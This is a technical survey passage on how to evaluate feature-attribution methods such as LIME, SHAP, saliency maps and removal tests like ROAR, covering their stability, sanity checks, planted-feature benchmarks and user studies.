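*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) studies classifiers that are linear in TF-IDF scores, which are high for words frequent in a document and rare elsewhere. With a wide kernel, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the product of the word's classifier weight and its TF-IDF score. For simple decision trees that check whether certain words are present, LIME gives large coefficients to those words and small ones to the rest. LIME therefore gives the right answer in these cases where it is known, which is necessary but not sufficient for trusting it on deep networks.

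### Kernel width, segmentation and fill-in colour

Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the kernel width, which is 0.25 by default. In one of their examples, the coefficient for the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. Gaudel et al. (2022), in *s-LIME*, found similar behaviour in LIME for tabular data, where the default width is 0.75. On a wine dataset, a width of 0.1 made every coefficient zero, and a width of 100 ordered the features differently from the default.

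The ridge penalty probably explains the zeros. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, point out that with a narrow kernel nearly every copy has a tiny weight, so the errors in the fit hardly count and the penalty drives the coefficients towards zero. They argue that LIME doesn't need the penalty, because ridge regression is meant for noisy data and LIME's data come straight from the classifier, without noise.

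LIME's scores depend on how the image is segmented, because LIME can only score whole superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a fixed shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel gets a coefficient of 1. If the shape spreads over p superpixels, each gets about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹ with a wide kernel. Splitting the same shape across four superpixels therefore gives each about 1/8, which lowers the total from 1 to about 1/2. Even if only a few pixels of the shape fall in a second superpixel, the first one's coefficient drops from 1 to about 1/2.

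Superpixel boundaries are unreliable. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that noise in an image can greatly change the sizes of the superpixels, and therefore the areas that LIME marks as relevant. It lets users draw superpixels by hand, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In a malaria case study, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) found that the default segmentation algorithm, quickshift, picked out more irrelevant areas of the image than the alternatives did. This comparison measures how plausible the explanations are rather than how faithful they are to the classifier.

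LIME can miss features that match its fill-in colour, just as Integrated Gradients can miss features that match its baseline. Filling a uniformly coloured superpixel with its own average colour changes nothing, so LIME gives a patch of plain blue sky a score near zero even if the classifier depends on it. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) instead fills the superpixel with generated content that matches the surroundings, and keeps the rest of LIME unchanged.

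### SHAP averages over every order

Occlusion removes each word from the full review. One could equally start from an empty review and add words, and the result would depend on the order. If "not" comes first, it changes the score by −0.1, and then "good" changes it by −0.5. If "good" comes first, it changes the score by 0.8, and then "not" changes it by −1.4. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players, averages over all the orders:

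- "not": (−0.1 − 1.4) / 2 = −0.75
- "good": (−0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.15

These add up to −0.6, the score of the review. For M features, with v(S) for the score when only the features in the set S are present, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that leave out i

Occlusion and the Shapley value therefore give "good" opposite signs. An editor who wants to know whether cutting "good" would raise the score should use occlusion, because the Shapley value of 0.15 suggests that a cut would lower it. Someone who wants to divide the −0.6 between the words should use Shapley values, because they add up to −0.6 and the occlusion scores don't.

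Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which applies the Shapley value to classifiers. They showed that among explanations that assign each feature a number and add the numbers up, only the Shapley value has three properties:

- Local accuracy: the scores add up to the prediction.
- Missingness: an absent feature scores zero.
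- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are doing, its score doesn't fall.

The theorem assumes that v is fixed, but v depends on what "absent" means. Suppose the user replaces a hidden word with a blank marker instead of deleting it, and "good" next to a blank scores 0.3 instead of 0.8. If the other scores stay the same, the Shapley value of "good" becomes (0.3 − 0.5) / 2 = −0.1, and its sign flips again. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the classifier's expected output given the values of the features in S. In practice, their method usually fills in absent features as if they were independent of the known ones, and Sarpong and Commey note that this gives different Shapley values whenever features are correlated.

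### KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley value by regression

An exact Shapley value requires the score of every subset. With 60 superpixels, there are 2⁶⁰ subsets, or more than 10¹⁸. Lundberg and Lee's way around this, KernelSHAP, uses the same kind of regression as LIME with a different weight for each subset:

π(S) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |S|) · |S| · (M − |S|)]

Here C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With these weights and no ridge penalty, a regression on all the subsets gives exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the line must pass through both of their scores. For four features, a subset of one or three gets a weight of 1/4 and a subset of two gets 1/8. LIME's kernel at its default width gives almost no weight to copies with nearly everything hidden, so the empty review had almost no influence on the result for "not good", and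 LIME agreed with occlusion.

On that review, KernelSHAP fits two scores that add up to −0.6 and are as close as possible to −0.1 for "not" alone and 0.8 for "good" alone. Since −0.1 and 0.8 add up to 0.7, which is 1.3 too much, the regression subtracts 0.65 from each, giving −0.75 for "not" and 0.15 for "good".

For larger inputs the software samples subsets. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, draws them with probability proportional to π, always includes the empty and full sets, and replaces their infinite weights with a large constant such as a million. It also corrects the weights for the chance that a subset appears in the sample. Estimating all the scores jointly is efficient. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early version of the SHAP work, regression gave much more accurate values than averaging over random orders, both on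 a decision tree that used 10 features and on one that used 3 out of 100. But the sampled subsets differ from run to run, so KernelSHAP, like LIME, can give different scores for the same input.

### Do two runs agree?

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that LIME was "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant copies get low weights. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, tested this on a random forest (a vote among 500 decision trees) that classifies breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. For tables of numbers, LIME draws random values for the features instead of hiding parts. Zhou and colleagues ran LIME 100 times on one patient's tumour, with 1,000 random points per run, and recorded the five most important features each time. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order changed between runs.

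They then measured the average Jaccard index between the top features of 20 runs. They did the same for a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from 24 hours of hospital records, which has 600 input values. The table shows one patient from each dataset, with S-LIME, their more stable version, alongside:

| Features compared | Tumour model, LIME | Tumour model, S-LIME | Sepsis network, LIME | Sepsis network, S-LIME |
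|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| Top 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| Top 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.0 |

Two runs of ordinary LIME on the sepsis network typically shared about two of their five features. A doctor who ran it once could not tell that most of the list might change on a second run. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) add in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* that coefficients can differ between runs in size or even sign. They left LIME and SHAP out of their own tests because both were known to be unstable.

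S-LIME estimates how many random points LIME needs. The Lasso step adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one most correlated with what the features already chosen leave unexplained. At each choice, S-LIME tests whether the gap between the best two candidates is large enough that a fresh sample would probably lead to the same choice. If it isn't, S-LIME estimates the sample size it needs and starts again. That size grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of points, and a tie would need infinitely many. Zhou and colleagues therefore capped the sample at 10,000 points for the tumour model and 100,000 for the sepsis network. Reaching the second cap means running the classifier a hundred times as often as ordinary LIME did. This is quick for a random forest, but Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that explaining one prediction of an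 Inception image network already took about ten minutes.

Other remedies have costs of their own:

- BayesLIME puts the regression in a Bayesian framework and estimates how uncertain the explanation is. Zhou and colleagues present S-LIME as a counterpart that doesn't require the user to choose a prior.
- A deterministic version of LIME fits its line to real training examples near the input instead of random points. It repeats exactly, but it can fit badly where training examples are sparse.
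- OptiLIME widens the kernel. Visani, Bagli and Chesani showed on a one-dimensional example that a wider kernel makes LIME more stable and its line a worse fit to the model. The user sets a minimum quality of fit, such as an R² of 0.9, and OptiLIME searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. The search took up to 60 trial settings in their example.

Of these, only OptiLIME addresses the kernel width, and none addresses the choice of features or fill-in. A larger sample makes LIME give the same explanation each time it is run with the same settings, but the "not good" example shows that those settings can be poorly chosen.

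More recent measurements favour SHAP. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran each method 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets, and counted how many of the top-ranked features kept clearly separated scores across runs. With a random forest, SHAP did at least as well as LIME on every input in two datasets, on 96% in the third and on 74% in the fourth. In the first two, SHAP's scores were practically identical in every run, which Conti and colleagues attribute to the large sample size. One of those datasets, on diabetes, has only eight features, so a sample can cover all 256 subsets. KernelSHAP cannot do this for a photograph with 60 superpixels, which has far too many subsets. As with max-sensitivity, a method that always returned the same arbitrary numbers would get a perfect score on this measure.

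For images, Garreau and Mardaoui's theorem guarantees that LIME's scores settle down given enough perturbed copies of the image, but the number required includes a factor of e^(4/ν²), where ν is the width. At the default width, this factor is e⁶⁴, or more than 10²⁷. This is a worst-case bound, and in their experiments on handwritten digits, five runs of LIME landed close to the predicted values with only 1,000 copies each. However, those experiments explained simple shape detectors and linear models, which are much smoother or simpler than a trained network. A practical way to check LIME on a particular photograph and network is to rerun it with new random seeds and compare the top five superpixels. Each rerun takes 1,000 classifier runs.

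## Does the explanation change when the model learns something different?

Rerunning LIME on one network tests only whether LIME's explanations are stable. To test whether explanations are faithful, researchers can change the network, because an explanation of what a network has learned should change when the network has learned something else or nothing at all.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

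Adebayo and colleagues, who compared saliency maps with an edge detector in 2018, also ran two tests of this kind. In the first, they replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers one block at a time, from the layer that produces the logits down towards the pixels. At each stage they recomputed the saliency maps and compared them with the originals. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and in a variant they randomised only a single layer.

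They compared maps partly by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. They computed it once with signed scores and once with absolute values. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and is 1 for identical pictures.

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights were randomized, so these methods passed. Guided Backpropagation produced nearly the same map at every stage and failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM map.

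With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, maps of a bird still looked like the bird after several blocks had been randomized, and the absolute rank correlation and SSIM stayed high. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. This happens because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose four pixels have the values (0, 0, 1, 1), a white pen stroke on a black background. A gradient of (5, −2, 2, 3) gives the product (0, 0, 2, 3), and an unrelated gradient of (−4, 1, −2, −3) gives (0, 0, −2, −3). With absolute values the two maps are identical, although the stroke counts for the class in the first and against it in the second. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed that multiplying by the input puts the input's structure into the map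 whatever the weights are, but found that conclusions about images don't carry over directly to text.

Even without that multiplication, a random convolutional network can produce outlines. Adebayo and colleagues worked through a network with a single 3 × 3 filter followed by a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it have an active ReLU. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform patch of the image, so the gradient is too. The gradient changes at an edge, which makes the edge show up in the map.

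For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them until it got more than 95% of the training images right. The network could only memorise the shuffled labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially compared with those of a properly trained network. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the attributions changed but the digit remained visible, and the researchers thought an analyst could easily mistake these maps for legitimate ones.

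### How much a pass or a fail proves

A network trained on digits should have a map that highlights the digit, since there is nothing else in the picture. A random network may respond to the digit for the same reason. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similar maps may therefore reflect the task and not the method. To separate the two, they designed tasks in which the right map differs from what an untrained network would highlight:

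- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit image, then trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy.
- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and gave the pair the label of whichever belonged to a chosen group of five classes. Their network reached about 77% accuracy.

In both tasks, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the object that determined the label, and the maps from the random network looked different. Guided Backpropagation can therefore be sensitive to the weights, although the 2018 results might suggest otherwise. However, the evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, and for an ordinary photograph of one centred object, the method still gives nearly the same map for a trained and an untrained network.

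The outcome also depends on the architecture. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, extended the tests to networks that find objects and draw boxes around them. They scored by eye how much the maps for 15 detections changed when the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD512 and 1 on Faster R-CNN. Guided Backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLU units, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, which explains its high score.

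Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the scoring. They prove that SSIM is lowest, on average, when the two versions of a map are uncorrelated random noise. A method that returned fresh noise every time would therefore get nearly the best possible score, and methods with noisy maps, such as the plain gradient, have an advantage unrelated to faithfulness. They also point out that whether Integrated Gradients passes depends on whether the signs are dropped. Sundararajan and Taly, two of its inventors, had shown in 2018 that it passes if the signs are kept.

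Their other objection is that randomising a network from the top preserves much of its behaviour. If the lower layers ignore a patch of lake, no choice of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to survive. Their theorem considers two equally large groups of units, with every unit in the first at least ten times as active as any unit in the second. With random weights in the next layer, the second group outweighs a positive contribution from the first in at most about 3% of cases. In networks with skip connections, the predictions can also stay similar. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the thousand logits remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a map that hardly changed was correct.

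They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, but that nobody should use the size of the change to rank methods. This seems right, provided the randomisation changed what the network computes. If it did, a map that stays the same for some images can't be evidence of what the network learned on them. A changed map shows only that the method depends on the weights somehow. Small repairs to a method are enough to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) repairs gradient times input by comparing each pixel's scores for all the labels and zeroing out pixels that don't favour the chosen one.

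The test is still in routine use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, lists versions that randomise the whole network, single layers, or successive layers from either end. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticism by Binder and colleagues and treats the test as a complementary diagnostic. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) proposes maps that can look like the output of an edge detector, so the test is a sensible check for them. After every weight had been randomised, the correlation between old and new maps on 100 ImageNet photographs was 0.278, and the highlighted regions overlapped by only 4%. This shows that the method isn't an edge detector, but not that the original maps are right. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers and scores the change as one minus the absolute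 correlation. Under that formula, a map whose signs had all reversed would count as unchanged.

### Planting a feature the network must use

A stronger test would compare the map with a known right answer. Researchers can get such an answer by building a dataset in which only one feature predicts the label, so that any accurate network must use that feature.

Earlier researchers pasted dogs and birds onto backgrounds that matched the label perfectly and assumed that the network would use the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found that a network trained on such data could also reach high accuracy from the animal alone, so the correct explanation was unknown. To avoid this problem, they took photographs of two similar bird species, kept each label with probability r, and flipped it otherwise. Without an added feature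 that predicts the new labels, no classifier's expected accuracy can exceed max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5 the labels are random, so the bird does not help predict them.

They then altered part of every photograph that had the new label "positive", using a watermark, a blur, pixel noise, or a change of brightness or hue. A network that scores above 95% on the altered photographs must be getting nearly all its information from the altered region. They trained 100 networks, and 70 reached that accuracy. For each of those 70, they computed the share of total absolute attribution that fell inside the region, which should be close to 100% if the explanation is accurate.

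No method consistently concentrated its attribution on the altered region. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution there when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. Results varied with the kind of alteration, and the methods were often better at detecting the presence of a watermark than its absence. A map is therefore especially likely to mislead when a negative prediction depends on a missing watermark. As the networks improved during training and depended more on the altered region, attribution to that region rose steadily only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP also did better on more visible watermarks, which people need the least help to find.

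The share of the attribution inside the region is a strict measure. If a watermark covers 5% of the pixels and each of its pixels scores ten times as much as a pixel elsewhere, its share is only 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.95), or 34%, although a viewer would easily spot it. A low share can mean that the map is diffuse rather than wrong. A plain gradient outside the region may also be a correct derivative, even if it doesn't show the user which pixels the network used.

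Before explaining a real network, Zhou and colleagues recommend training a similar one that must rely on a known feature and checking whether the explanation method finds it. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had already found with a related benchmark that some methods are more prone than others to false positives, where the method marks features the network hardly uses.

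### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

An engineer checking a hospital's classifier, unlike the tester in a dry run, usually doesn't know where to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays (predicting bone age), knee X-rays (arthritis) and photographs of dog breeds. They added a shortcut (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check whether the network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images of other classes. They called a network "spurious" if its prediction switched to the shortcut's class for more than 85% of these images, and "normal" if it switched for less than 10% with every shortcut.

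They compared maps by SSIM. Two unrelated natural images score below 0.005, and they read 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network, tagged X-ray: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network, tagged X-ray: similarity to a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
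| Untagged X-ray: similarity between the two networks' maps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All four methods marked the tag when the network used it (first row), but they also marked it when the network ignored it (second row). For dog breeds, the gradient maps of the normal network resembled the tag more closely (0.76) than those of the spurious network did (0.71). So an engineer who saw the tag highlighted in a map could not conclude that the network depended on it.

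The third row applies to an engineer who has only untagged images. Guided Backpropagation gave such similar maps for the two networks that the engineer would see nothing wrong. The other methods gave different maps for the two networks, but the engineer would have no clean network for comparison. With the blurred background, none of the methods reliably showed that the network relied on the shortcut, even when the tester knew about it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts.

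Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model, and some had been warned about possible shortcuts. For the spurious network, the median answer was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, with or without the warning. The maps made people a little more cautious, but the only group that rejected the network, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names.

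Attributions can still help an engineer who already suspects a visible shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing them for images that contain the shortcut, and for the class it is supposed to predict. Because attributions can give false positives, it is also worth adding the shortcut to other images to see whether the predictions switch. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to sort their networks.

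### Do the maps help people predict the network?

Some studies ask people what they think of a map. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they inspired trust. Such ratings measure plausibility. It is more informative to have people use the map for a task with right and wrong answers.

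Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 lay people a photograph, a network's label and its confidence score, and asked whether the label was correct. Some people also saw a heat map from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the set of pixels that best preserves the class score. Others saw the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class. One group saw the output of a salient-object detector, a network that outlines the main object in a picture without using the classifier.

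| Shown with the label and confidence score | Correct on ImageNet | Correct on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

These figures include adversarial images, which make the task harder. On ImageNet the three kinds of heat map did not differ significantly, and on dog breeds Extremal Perturbation made people significantly worse. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy for ordinary photographs in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, accepting or rejecting labels by a confidence threshold was 80.8% accurate, people with only the confidence score were 84.8% accurate, and people with heat maps were up to four points more accurate than that. The salient-object detector's maps also helped, even though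 they contain no information about the classifier, so at least part of the benefit of a heat map must come from something other than faithfulness, such as drawing attention to the object.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, designed a better test of understanding. Their 1,150 participants studied photographs with the network's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then had to predict the network's answer on new photographs without any maps. (If the maps had been available, one that merely encoded the answer would have given it away.) A control group saw maps from a method that ignores the network. The table shows accuracy over three rounds relative to people who had seen no maps, so values above 1 mean that the maps helped:

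| Method | Husky or wolf | Two plant families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps that ignore the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, snow or grass, rather than the animal. After the third round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people without maps. This is good evidence that the maps conveyed something true about that network. In the plant task, where the classifier relied on leaf details such as veins and edges, the plain gradient did best and Grad-CAM's advantage was not significant. No method helped in the task with the two foxes.

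Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a map shows which part of an image affects the network's output, but not which property of that part matters. Highlighting the snow is enough to reveal that the husky classifier relies on it, but highlighting a fox's ear doesn't show whether the ear's shape or its colour mattered. They found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. They also found little relation between how useful a method was and its score on a deletion test of faithfulness, and any relation seemed to be negative. So a faithful map may be of no use to the person reading it.

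### Why agreement with radiologists is weaker evidence

In medicine, a natural check is whether the map marks the disease. Researchers tested seven saliency methods this way on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or a lung lesion, on a set of test images, and three other radiologists did the same to show how well people agree. The researchers measured the overlap between outlines (the shared area divided by the total area covered) and the hit rate, or how often the highest-scoring point fell inside the outline.

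Grad-CAM, applied to the DenseNet121 network, generally did best of the seven. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap was 24% lower than the second group of radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% lower. It did worst on small findings and on those with complicated shapes. For lung lesions, its overlap was 76% lower. On two findings, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid), its overlap was higher than the radiologists'. Overlap also tended to be higher when the classifier was more confident, though only weakly (rank correlation 0.285).

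These figures show that a doctor should not use the maps to find the edge of a lesion. They are much weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the outlines record where the disease is, not which pixels the classifier used. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes how a map may highlight the object when the network is using something else, or miss the object when the network is using it.

The classifier detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but the map's highest point fell on the device only 35.5% of the time. The classifier may rely on some other sign that a patient has a device, in which case the map may be right. Or it may use the device itself, and Grad-CAM's grid is too coarse to locate a thin tube or the map is wrong for some other reason. The radiologists' outlines can't distinguish between these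 possibilities, but a planted tag could, as could hiding the device and checking whether the classifier still detects it.

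## Does removing the highlighted features change the prediction?

Hiding the tube on a chest X-ray tests one guess about one classifier. A removal test applies the same idea to a whole attribution and doesn't require a planted feature or a radiologist's outline.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A toy classifier that Shanklin and colleagues constructed makes a convenient example. Its input has four features, which one can picture as four patches of a photograph, each either shown or blanked out. These are its scores for the predicted class:

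| Patches shown | Score |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| All but patch 1 | 8 |
| All but patch 2 | 17 |
| All but patch 3 | 18 |
| All but patch 4 | 19 |
| 1 and 2 only | 1 |
| 2 and 3 only | 7 |
| 3 and 4 only | 6 |
| 1 and 4 only | 5 |
| One patch or none | 0 |

Suppose an attribution gives patches 1 to 4 the scores 12, 3, 2 and 1. Its deletion curve tracks the classifier's score as we blank patch 1, then patch 2 as well, and so on. The classifier's score goes 20, 8, 6, 0, 0, with an average of 6.8. A lower average is better, because a good ranking should start with the patches whose removal lowers the score most. The insertion curve starts from a blank image and restores the patches in the same order. The classifier's score goes 0, 0, 1, 19, 20, with an average of 8.0, and higher is better. For a real photograph, each step covers many pixels, and researchers report the area under the curve,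 which is essentially the same average.

### Lost evidence or a strange picture?

A classifier's score can fall after pixels are deleted because it has lost evidence, or because the altered photograph looks unlike anything in its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to name the object was therefore still in the remaining pixels, and the original network's drop came largely from the pictures' unfamiliar appearance.

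Their test, ROAR (Remove and Retrain), therefore trains a new network after each removal:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image with the original network.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour. Make further copies of the dataset with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each damaged training set, five times over, and average their accuracy on the matching test set.

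A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues also removed pixels at random and in the order given by an edge detector, two baselines that do not use the network.

On all three datasets (ImageNet, bird species and dishes of food), and at every level of removal, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than the random ranking and no better than the edge detector. SmoothGrad also did worse than the random ranking. Applied to the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, it did worse than a single unsmoothed map, even though it took 15 times as much computation. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy gradient before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients, did far better than the random ranking. Squaring without adding noise helped only a little. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why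 these two methods worked so well, but noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

### Retraining answers a different question

ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained networks, not of the original network that the attributions describe. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

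Unchanged accuracy after retraining is weaker evidence that a map is unfaithful. Suppose every photograph of a class has the same watermark in two corners and the original network uses only the left one. A faithful map marks the left watermark, but the retrained network learns to use the right one, so accuracy doesn't change. Hooker and colleagues expected to spot such cases from a sharp drop in accuracy when the last copy is removed, but that drop occurs only if the pixels ranked for removal include the right watermark too.

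ROAR measures how much information about the label a new network could get from the removed pixels, whereas faithfulness concerns what the existing network does with them. The ROAR paper's own test on artificial data shows the difference. The data had 16 features, all sharing a common source of noise, and only four carried any signal about the label. The test removed features from a linear model's input in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until the first informative feature was removed, which the paper took as proof that ROAR was right. However, a linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to subtract the shared noise, so deleting them does break the original model.

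ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the removed region. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised for a 2026 workshop) compares two ways of removing 50% of each bird photograph without using the network to choose the pixels. The retrained network reached 71% accuracy when the removed pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. Neighbouring pixels contain mostly the same information, so scattered removal destroys little of it.

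They then blurred finished saliency maps before using them to choose pixels. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. Replacing each value with the largest one nearby improved the score in 74 of 81. Before any blurring, the patchiness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods. Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse to begin with, showed no consistent gain. Some of the lead that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad have over a random ranking, which removes scattered pixels, may therefore come from removing compact regions and not from containing more information about the network.

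The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. If a map marks exactly the pixels of a bird, replacing them with a flat colour leaves a bird-shaped silhouette, and a retrained network could learn to recognise the species from the outline. Rong and colleagues identified this leak in 2022 and proposed ROAD (Remove and Debias), which removes pixels in a way that keeps the image closer to an ordinary one. ROAD addresses the leak but not the preference for compact removed regions. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, the two kinds of blurring improved the score in 78 and 76 of 81 comparisons.

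### A blank patch is not blank to the network

People see a grey square as covering part of a picture, but a network receives it as more grey pixels. The fill-in that replaces removed pixels is meant to represent missing information, but it also affects the prediction, a distortion that Jain and colleagues (2022) called missingness bias. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, released in December 2025, gave a ResNet50 images containing only fill-in. For most of the fill-ins they tried, the network still named a class with confidence.

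A convolutional network's filters slide over a complete grid and need a number at every position, so removed pixels must be replaced with other values. A vision transformer receives the image as a sequence of patches and can in principle leave some of them out, which makes removal somewhat better defined. Jain and colleagues studied this difference between the two architectures. The usual technique for transformers is attention masking, which blocks the chosen patches from the calculation that lets patches exchange information, so they don't need replacement values.

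Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared attention masking with three painted fill-ins. Their classifier, built on a vision transformer, sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and they tested it on 116 scans. These are some of its deletion scores, where lower is better:

| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
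|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

(Gradient Attention Rollout combines the transformer's attention weights across layers, using gradients to tie them to a class. HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that skips the averaging of gradients over positions.)

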